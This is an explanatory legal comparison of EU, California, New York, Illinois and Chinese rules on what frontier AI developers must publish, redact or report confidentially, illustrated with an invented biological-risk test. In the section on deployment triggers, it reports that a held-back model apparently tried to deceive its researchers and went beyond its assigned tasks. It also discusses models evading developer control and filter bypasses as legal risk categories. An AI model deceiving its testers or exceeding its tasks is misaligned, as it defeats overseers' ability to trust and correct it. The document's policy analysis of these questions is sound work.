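# Transparency Mandates and Confidentiality Rules for Frontier AI Findings: The EU, California, New York and China Compared

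## The laws, whom they bind and what counts as a finding

Frontier AI transparency law governs what developers of the most capable AI models must tell the public, what they must tell a government in private, and what they may or must keep secret. The European Union's duties for these developers began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, while New York's and Illinois's begin in January 2027. China has run a filing system for public AI services since 2023. Before these duties began, American and European developers published safety information voluntarily, usually in documents called system cards or model cards. California made reporting mandatory because, according to the legislative findings in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

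The same laws also allow developers to redact what they publish and provide for private reports to officials. A description of how a model helps with a weapon may itself help with the weapon, and a developer's test methods may be valuable to a rival. A model sold worldwide usually falls under several of these laws, which raises the question of whether information that one government orders a developer to publish can stay confidential elsewhere.

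### Findings and their three layers

A finding is anything a developer, outside evaluator or authority learns about a model's behaviour, safeguards, incidents or dangerous capabilities. The statutes use narrower terms, such as "assessment", "result" and "incident".

Take an invented example. A developer wants to know whether its new model helps people with little training to make a biological weapon. It gives one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, and experts grade the plans that each group writes. The finding has three layers:

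- **Headline:** the model gives real help with biological weapons.
- **Summary:** the group with the model scored twice as high as the other, experts did the grading, and the developer added a filter before release.
- **Detail:** the questions, the model's answers, the marking scheme and the handful of prompts that still get past the filter.

Publishing a finding's headline embarrasses the developer somewhat, but the details could give a reader harmful instructions. Any question about whether a finding is confidential should therefore specify which of the two it means. Much of the apparent disagreement between governments disappears when the headline and the details are considered separately.

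### The instruments

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all member states. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for the most capable class, "models with systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice accompanies that chapter. Its signatories promise, among other things, to give a risk document called a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers may also show compliance by other adequate means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

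California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a risk-management framework and a transparency report for each new model, and to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual audits, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* recounts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed both provisions and copied most of California's text. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it as the first state law with this requirement.

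All three state laws rely on disclosure far more than on limits to what a model may do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, defends that choice, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services instead require companies to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public a service that could sway public opinion.

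### Coverage, dates and penalties

The US and EU thresholds count computing operations, meaning the individual arithmetic steps that go into training a model.

| Law | Who is covered | Compute and revenue thresholds | Territorial reach | Enforcer | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for models with systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations; no revenue test | Any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever its seat | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
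| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | 10^26 operations; "large" above $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included | No territorial clause | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only |
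| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Same as California | No limit mentioned in Levi and colleagues' summary | Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public | None | Services to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators | 15 August 2023 | No fixed sum; penalties come from other statutes |

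The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Some sources still describe the version that the March amendments replaced. Levi and colleagues, for instance, cite its 100-person harm threshold and its $100 million test for computing costs.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a developer with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million. A single violation in California costs at most $1 million, which a large developer might treat as a modest business expense. For now, the European maximum may matter less in practice. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin, notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those fail. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

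The EU amended the AI Act in summer 2026, so any comparison needs to be checked against the new text. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which Cooley reports entered into force on 27 July, mostly delays the rules for high-risk AI systems. It does not change the classification and duties of general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55), the confidentiality rule (Article 78), the Commission's powers over model providers (Articles 88 to 94) or the fines (Article 101). *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, still gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for both the model duties and Article 78.

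Two neighbouring provisions did change. Article 75 now gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one office will often supervise both a model and the chatbot built on it. Under Article 56(6), the Commission now publishes an assessment of a code of practice's adequacy and can no longer approve the code by an implementing act. According to a recital, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Signing the Code therefore does not prove that a developer obeys the Act, although the Commission must take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

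California's rules may change next. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside companies and wider incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on 18 November. SB 53 stands as enacted for now, unless Congress or a court displaces it.

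### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California and New York define catastrophic risk in identical words, and Illinois uses the same measure. The state laws' duties mostly do not cover findings outside that definition.

A catastrophic risk, as the California Legislature defines it, is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

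- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California and New York do not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information already public in substantially similar form or from lawful federal government activity, or if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. In the biological example, a model that only repeats textbook content poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, but one that corrects a novice's failed protocol may well pose one.

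SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so the law is likely to leave gaps. If a model breaks into a computer system, injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, its developer must report this as a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake.

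The EU's term, "systemic risk", is wider. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. A finding that a model can shift people's beliefs at scale would belong in a European Model Report but would probably not need to appear in a Californian transparency report.

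### Why the same developers fall under several laws

None of these laws depends on where a company has its headquarters. The AI Act applies to providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). New York's law applies to models that operate even partly in the state. SB 53 has no territorial clause, and Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state law does not reach beyond the state's borders. The presumption offers little protection to a company that trains its models in San Francisco, since that work takes place within the state.

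The compute thresholds add to the overlap. The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European one, so the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies to every frontier model in the American sense once its developer sells it in Europe. The developer of a model between the two thresholds has European duties but no American ones. An American company with more than $500 million in revenue and customers in Paris and New York will therefore be subject to the laws of the EU and, from January 2027, of three states. Chinese law will rarely apply to it, because the leading American developers do not offer their models in China.

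The developers that could fall under all the regimes are Chinese. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance meet the revenue test. It is harder to tell whether smaller companies do, because the test also counts the revenue of affiliates under common control. For example, DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer have the same controlling owner, so the fund's revenue would count too.

The main uncertainty is training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of a model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each token, or word fragment) times the number of tokens it was trained on.

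- DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.0 × 10^24.
- Alibaba gave 36 trillion tokens and just over a trillion total parameters for Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, but no active count. If it activates about a twentieth of its parameters, as DeepSeek-V3 does, it comes out near 10^25.

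By those estimates, DeepSeek and Moonshot were at about a thirtieth of the American threshold, and Alibaba was at about a tenth, close to the European threshold. The estimates leave out later reinforcement learning, which the American laws count, and the models are all more than a year old, so the figures are better treated as minimums than as estimates for late 2026. Alibaba seems the most likely of the three to cross the American threshold. The European threshold is lower, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users.

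### Rules for developers and rules for officials

Whether overlapping laws conflict depends mainly on whom each rule binds. Publication duties bind developers, while most confidentiality rules bind officials.

SB 53 contains both a transparency mandate and a confidentiality rule. The developer must publish a transparency report and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The statute exempts that summary from the California Public Records Act, the law under which citizens can demand state documents, and requires the office to restrict access to staff who need to know. These restrictions apply only to the office's handling of its copy and do not stop the developer from publishing the same summary itself.

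The EU's *Article 78*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, probably binds those who receive a developer's information, including outside experts who work for the AI Office, and leaves the developer free to talk about its own model. It imposes confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". Someone could argue that this includes a developer, since it applies the Act whenever it runs a test that the Act requires. That reading is weak because the duty covers information "obtained in carrying out their tasks" and exists to protect things like a company's trade secrets, which the company itself can reveal without wronging anyone. The European Commission's *Recital 167* also links the duty with trust and cooperation between authorities.

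Permission to redact is not a prohibition either. A developer that may leave a passage out may also leave it in.

A true conflict therefore requires a bar on disclosure, meaning a law, order or contract that forbids the developer itself to disclose the finding. Suppose the developer in the biological example has given the AI Office its full test results in confidence, and California then requires a public summary. The developer can publish the summary while the AI Office keeps the details confidential, and both comply with the law. Now suppose a government with power over the developer has classified the test result, including the headline finding. California's duty to publish and the secrecy order then apply to the same developer and the same information, and the developer cannot obey both unless one gives way.

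## What developers must publish

The American laws impose very similar publication duties. Section 22757.12 of California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework describing how it looks for and deals with catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each model it deploys, summarising what it found. Section 1421 of New York's RAISE Act repeats both duties almost word for word. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does the same and adds an audit.

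| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the developer "handles" them | Same as California |
| Transparency reports due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with machine-readable summaries |
| Access that does not count as deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Same, plus research on the model |
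| Published audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

### Safety frameworks

The ten topics include the thresholds at which a developer treats a capability as potentially catastrophic and its use of outside assessors. The framework must also describe which safeguards the developer applies, how it reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and what it does after an incident. It must explain how the developer manages risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

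A framework describes procedures, so a developer can comply without revealing any finding. In the biological example, the framework would describe the trial with two groups of volunteers and give the score that counts as dangerous. The actual score would go in the transparency report.

A developer that publishes a framework must then follow it. Under the California Legislature's text, breaking one's own framework carries the same maximum penalty as failing to publish one. This gives developers a reason to draft vaguely, because the Attorney General can enforce a promise to hold back any model above a fixed score but has very little to enforce in a promise to weigh appropriate safeguards.

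New York's "in detail" wording may be a partial remedy, though the Act does not define how much detail is enough. A developer can satisfy both California and New York with one document, so from January 2027 the New York wording will probably set the standard for what large developers publish everywhere, if the state's Attorney General is willing to enforce it.

Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could therefore apparently loosen a danger threshold on 1 March, deploy a model under the new threshold on 10 March and not publish the change until 30 March.

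New York can also expand its publication duties without a new statute. Section 1429 authorises the office that runs the Act to write regulations and allows it to consider further publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. The New York State Senate's text gives "post-critical safety incident information" as one example. Requiring developers to publish this would be a large change, since incident reports now go to officials in private and the public gets only anonymised totals. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have registered with them, but the lists will not include information about the developers' models.

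### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report with each new model. The report lists the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, so it contains hardly any findings.

The findings come from large developers, whose reports must also summarise four things:

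- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model.

The statutes list the assessments and their results separately, so a report that describes the tests but omits how the model performed would be incomplete. Of the three layers of a finding, the duty covers the headline and the summary. However, none of the laws defines how long or precise a summary must be, and New York's "in detail" applies only to the framework. If the developer in the biological example wrote only that it had tested for biological risk and judged the result acceptable, it would hardly have reported a result, because a reader could not tell whether the model had doubled the volunteers' scores or left them unchanged. A court would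 probably require more than that, although none has ruled on it yet.

A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to name them. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. If an evaluator's tests formed part of the assessment under the framework, the developer must summarise their results along with its own. If a government institute tested the model under a separate voluntary arrangement, the developer could argue that it need only mention the institute's involvement.

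Developers may, and do, put all of this in a larger document such as a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has separate sections for evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation. Both cards also cover subjects the state laws do not address, such as how well the models avoid deceiving users.

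Illinois requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which the statute links to verifying claims about models. In 2027, developers must provide summaries of assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. The framework they already publish for California should serve until then.

### When a model counts as deployed

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. Employees are not third parties, so a company can use a model in-house for months without publishing anything about it, although a large company must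 still send the state its confidential risk summaries.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much this trigger leaves out. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, it announced that it was holding the model back. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model pursued its tasks more persistently than before, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Citing the Journal, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

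Few findings about a model matter more than that it deceives the people testing it, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish its findings of deception if it gave outsiders access only to evaluate the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes a choice not to release the model, while NPR calls it a delay. The difference doesn't matter legally, because the duty to publish begins only if OpenAI deploys the model.

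OpenAI's framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments before deployment, so the public could read about the procedure for stopping a deployment but not about its findings in this case. The incident rules would not have made those findings public either, because they lead only to a confidential report and exclude deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

OpenAI has since published safety documents for later models, including the 26 October entry for GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The transparency duty for each of those models covers that model's risks. It does not require the developer to report what went wrong with a related unreleased model, even if the two share much of their training.

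One argument for this gap is that developers might look less hard for alarming results in unfinished models if they had to publish every one. Another is that a model nobody outside the company can use poses less danger to the public, though this argument weakens as companies make heavier use of unreleased models for their own work. California and New York recognise the danger of internal use in their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading its developer's control, but the resulting assessments go to officials and not to the public.

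A developer that releases a model only to selected users must still publish a transparency report on its public website. For example, if a developer gives a model with strong hacking skills to forty banks and software companies so that they can find and fix holes in their own systems, it has deployed the model, because third parties are using it. The statutes set no minimum number of users and make no exception for invitation-only access. If the developer later opens the same model to all customers, it must publish another report only if it has substantially modified the model.

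The developer might call the arrangement a preview and ask the banks for feedback. The exception applies only if the *primary* purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Banks that pay for the model and use it to repair real systems look like ordinary users, even if they also give feedback. A two-week trial on dummy systems, with every result sent to the developer, looks like evaluation. Many preview programmes will fall between these cases, and the statutes do not settle whether the developer's purpose or the customer's counts. Illinois also has an exception for researching the model, which is useful mainly to academics who study how a model works without formally evaluating it.

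A large developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new transparency report, so the company partly controls how often it has to publish. The duty to publish also applies only at deployment. If a user discovers a month after launch that a simple trick defeats the biological filter, the state laws do not require the developer to update its report. The discovery will become public through these laws only if the developer substantially modifies the model or New York's office later requires disclosure.

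### What becomes public in the European Union

The AI Act itself requires developers to publish few findings. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. The duty is largely meant to help copyright holders and applies whether or not a model carries systemic risk. The summary contains no test results, though it might occasionally help an outside expert guess at a capability, for instance by showing that a developer trained on a large collection of biology papers.

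Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6* reproduces the provision, which sets no deadline for the first list. An entry would tell the public only that the model belongs to the most capable class. For a model above the 10^25 threshold, that mostly reflects the amount of computing used to train it. An entry would be more informative if the Commission had designated the model for its capabilities. A provider that disagrees with such a designation can ask for a reassessment only after six months, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

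The confidentiality rule in Article 78 covers anything the Commission obtains under the heavier duties for models with systemic risk, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. So the European counterpart to a Californian transparency report has to come from the voluntary Code of Practice. Measure 10.2 of the Code is about public transparency, and the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* gives it in full.

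Signatories promise to publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports. The public version of a Model Report includes high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the risk assessment results. Signatories may remove material to keep safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. These terms resemble California's rule but cover more kinds of risk. However, the promise applies only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

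How much this promise requires depends on what "necessary" means. A signatory could argue that publication is almost never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full Model Report and can demand tests or safeguards without the public's help. The opposing argument is that outsiders find errors a small office misses. Independent researchers cannot check a risk assessment they have never seen, and a hospital or power company cannot prepare for a capability it has not heard of. The Code favours this second reading, because it directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. But Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the signatory decides until the AI Office objects.

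The measure also exempts any model that is "similarly safe or safer", which broadly means the signatory can show that it is no riskier than a reference model the signatory has good grounds to consider safe. A developer that releases a small upgrade may therefore have nothing to publish in Europe, but may have to publish a transparency report in California if the upgrade counts as a new model or a substantial modification.

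Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline for publication. The Code does set deadlines for the framework, which a signatory must confirm at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, but confirmation is an internal step. A signatory could publish its summaries weeks after launch and still meet its commitment, whereas California requires them no later than deployment.

When a large developer sells the same model in Europe and the United States, California's law will often determine what Europeans can read. Measure 10.2 adds most when a risk falls outside the American definition or when a developer has duties only in Europe.

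### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois House passed an audit requirement by 110 votes to none two months after New York dropped its own, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, it must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or early 2029.

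Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* introduces the Act's audits as safety audits of frontier models, which could lead readers to expect too much of them. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section of the Act that contains the framework and transparency duties. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore receive a clean report even if its model is dangerous.

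The report is still likely to contain information that no other law makes public. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the requirements and the developer's explanation for it, and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. If a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, for example, the outside auditor must report this and the developer must publish the finding, subject to redactions. The auditor can also compare everything the developer has published under the Act with the unredacted versions.

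Developers keep much control over the audit. They may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, require that documents be read in reading rooms at their own offices, and impose confidentiality. They also choose and pay the auditor, although neither side may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable firms, because ordinary auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The quality of the early reports will probably depend more on which auditors are available than on what the statute requires the reports to contain.

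### False and misleading statements

All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless error can break the law.

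The ban applies whether or not a model has been deployed, and a developer can violate it in a blog post or an interview as well as in an official document. OpenAI did not have to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, but anything it chose to say about catastrophic risk from that model had to be accurate.

A developer's confidential reports may lawfully contain more than its public ones, because the statutes only require developers to publish a summary, and they allow redactions. The problem arises when the public version gives a different impression. For instance, the developer in the biological example might tell the AI Office in its confidential report that a handful of prompts still get past the filter.

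If the transparency report describes the filter and says that determined users can sometimes bypass it, the two reports are consistent, and the prompts can stay secret. If the transparency report claims that the filter blocks all such requests, the claim is false and the confidential report is evidence that the company knew. A transparency report that praises the filter without mentioning the bypass is harder to judge, because each sentence may be true but readers will believe the problem is solved. Whether that is materially misleading would depend on how easy the bypass is and how heavily the developer relies on the filter to justify the release.

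A confidential report therefore limits what a developer can safely claim in public, even if the public never sees it. It is a dated record of what the company knew, which makes a defence of good faith difficult. The same applies if the developer learns of a bypass after launch. It need not update its old transparency report, but if it repeats the old claim about the filter in a new announcement, it is making a new statement while knowing about the bypass.

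The ban on misleading claims covers only risks within the legal definition, so a misleading claim about a model's power to manipulate voters would normally fall outside it. The ban also applies to small frontier developers, but the penalty clauses in California and New York refer only to large ones. Other laws against deceptive business conduct still apply to small and large developers.

### What listed companies owe investors

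US securities law also requires developers with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic, to discuss material risks to the business in annual and quarterly reports. They must report certain events, including material cybersecurity incidents, within days. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, whether or not it involves danger to the public. A finding that forces a company to cancel its main product of the year could therefore be material even if it threatened nobody's life, while a serious finding about a minor research model might not be.

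Securities law applies whether or not a model is deployed, so it can cover a model that a listed company shelves. But it does not require companies to disclose every material fact as soon as they learn it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the misleading-statements provision of the main antifraud rule, although half-truths do. The standard is stricter for share offering documents, where investors can sue if a company omits a material fact that the rules required it to include.

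A risk warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to pursue a claim that Alphabet had left its risk warnings unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed the data of Google+ users. A listed AI developer would face a similar legal risk if it warned investors that its models might deceive their overseers when its own tests had already shown them doing so.

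## What developers may redact from published documents

A developer that must publish a safety framework or a transparency report may black out parts of it. Section 22757.12(f) of California's SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" for one of five purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
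- to comply with "any federal or state law".

Section 1421(5) of New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Act both repeat this list almost word for word. All three states require the developer to describe what it has redacted and keep the full text for five years.

The permission to redact applies only to documents that a developer publishes. Martinez, writing in the *American University Business Law Review*, infers that a developer may not redact what it sends only to officials, such as its assessments of risk from internal use.

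Developers can also withhold information without redacting anything because, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in September 2025, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. If a developer leaves sensitive information out of a summary from the start, it has no redaction to describe and no unredacted text to keep. A vague summary is therefore more convenient than a visible redaction, which draws attention. The redaction clause probably governs only a small part of what companies withhold.

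### Who decides and who can check

On every ground, the developer initially decides what to redact and needs no one's approval. The statutes do not define "necessary", but it most naturally means that a developer may remove only information that would harm the protected interest if published. On that reading, a company that can protect a secret by deleting one number may not delete the whole paragraph. An over-redacted report is arguably not the "compliant document" the law requires. If so, the Attorney General can sue a large developer for the usual penalty.

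The Attorney General would first have to find out what was redacted. None of the three redaction clauses gives officials a right to see the full text. In California, they would have to use general investigative powers, or sue and demand the text as evidence. An employee might also tell them. California law protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and a developer may not forbid such reports by contract.

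New York's Act has no whistleblower clause, but it lets the state's new office consider a rule requiring developers to submit their frameworks. These would presumably arrive in full, since the permission to redact covers only published documents. In Illinois, the independent auditors see the unredacted versions and will also have to check whether developers have obeyed the redaction clause, because it is in the section they audit. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the state can request the auditor's report, though only with redactions that the clause permits.

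### The five grounds

Trade secrets are the broadest ground for redaction. Neither California nor New York defines the term in its Act, but American law generally protects information that a company keeps secret and that has commercial value because rivals do not know it. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argues that this could cover test procedures, knowledge of what does not work and even the fact that a model has reached a certain capability. If it covers capabilities, a developer could redact the main finding of a test. The trade secret claim would be weak for the biological test, because rivals gain little from learning that a model helps novices with weapons. It would be stronger for a model that can automate AI research, since competitors might learn from the finding that a particular approach works.

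The trade secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets. Developers often license data or hire evaluators under confidentiality agreements, but a private contract is not a "law" that could justify redaction. Martinez suggests that a developer could still argue that federal or state law requires it to protect a partner's secrets. The developer risks breaching the contract if it redacts too little and a penalty if it redacts too much, so she recommends that new agreements expressly permit the disclosures SB 53 requires. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) listed the protection of trade secrets among the questions companies were struggling with before the law took effect.

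The cybersecurity ground also covers only the developer's own systems. A developer can redact which tools guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), although its framework must describe its security practices in general. If a test shows that a model can break into another company's widely used accounting program, the developer needs the public-safety ground to withhold the flaw. A security expert could tell the Attorney General whether a given type of information would help an attacker, but would have to see the redacted passage to know whether it contained that information.

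To redact for public safety, a developer must be able to show that publication would make harm more likely. This ground suits the details of a dangerous finding, such as the prompts that get past a filter, but is a poor fit for most headline findings. Checking the justification takes subject expertise, so a state lawyer reviewing the biological test would need a biologist's help.

Developers can redact material on national security grounds, an unusual judgment for a private company to make. Federal law already compels them to withhold classified results, so this ground matters mainly for unclassified material, such as a test of whether a model can plan attacks on military supply lines. A state Attorney General is badly placed to dispute such a claim and would probably ask a federal agency. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal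 body and a developer, so a secrecy clause in such a contract could remove the duty to publish altogether. New York's Act has no such exception, so a developer there would have to rely on one of the five grounds for redaction.

Compliance with federal or state law is the easiest ground to check, because the developer must be able to name the law. A redaction is necessary on this ground only if the law forbids publication, not if it merely lets a company keep the information secret. Rules on classified information, export controls and the privacy of volunteers' medical data could qualify.

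### Foreign law is not a ground

New York's last ground for redaction covers only compliance with federal and state law, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shortens it to "comply with law", which could lead a reader to think that any country's law will do. The statute's national-security ground is likewise limited to the United States. If an authority in Brussels or Beijing orders a developer to keep a finding secret, the order does not by itself justify a redaction under California or New York law. Whether or not legislators had this in mind, the omission is sensible because a foreign-law ground would let any government keep a risk from American readers by passing a secrecy law.

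The wording gives some support to the argument that the omission hardly matters because the other grounds cover most of what a foreign government would want to hide. The legislatures limited the trade-secret and cybersecurity grounds to the developer's own trade secrets and cybersecurity, but they did not limit whose safety counts as "public safety". A developer can therefore redact a passage to protect people in Paris or Shanghai.

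The argument justifies redacting some layers of a finding more easily than others. If a European defence laboratory supplied the questions for the biological test, and its national law made the whole exercise secret, the developer could redact the questions to protect public safety. It could also leave out the laboratory's name, but it would still have to summarise the result if the test formed part of its assessment under its framework. To hide that the model doubled the volunteers' scores, it would have to argue that disclosing this alone would endanger the public. Chinese secrecy law could put a Chinese developer in the same position.

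The other grounds therefore cover most details, some summaries and very few headlines. American classification rules also protect secrets that foreign governments share with the US government, so a developer bound by those rules could cite federal law to redact them. Otherwise, the developer has to justify the redaction as if the foreign secrecy order did not exist.

The EU Code of Practice has a broader clause. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories may redact the Model Report they give the AI Office when "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it, whichever country's laws those are. But that report is confidential, and the Code's rule for published summaries has no equivalent clause.

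### A redacted paragraph

An invented paragraph about the biological test shows how the clause could work in practice. The developer's full text might be:

> Sixty volunteers without laboratory training each wrote a plan for a biological task. The 30 who used the model scored 44 out of 100 on average, and the 30 who had only a search engine scored 22. Most of the difference came from step six, where the model corrected a common mistake. Experts graded every plan in half the usual time by comparing it with six sample plans. We have since added a filter that blocks 97% of dangerous requests, but the four phrasings in Appendix D still get past it.

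The published version could be:

> Sixty volunteers without laboratory training each wrote a plan for a biological task. The 30 who used the model scored 44 out of 100 on average, and the 30 who had only a search engine scored 22. Most of the difference arose at [redacted: a stage of the task; public safety]. Experts graded every plan by [redacted: a faster grading method; trade secret]. We have since added a filter that blocks 97% of dangerous requests. [Redacted: phrasings that still get past the filter; public safety.]

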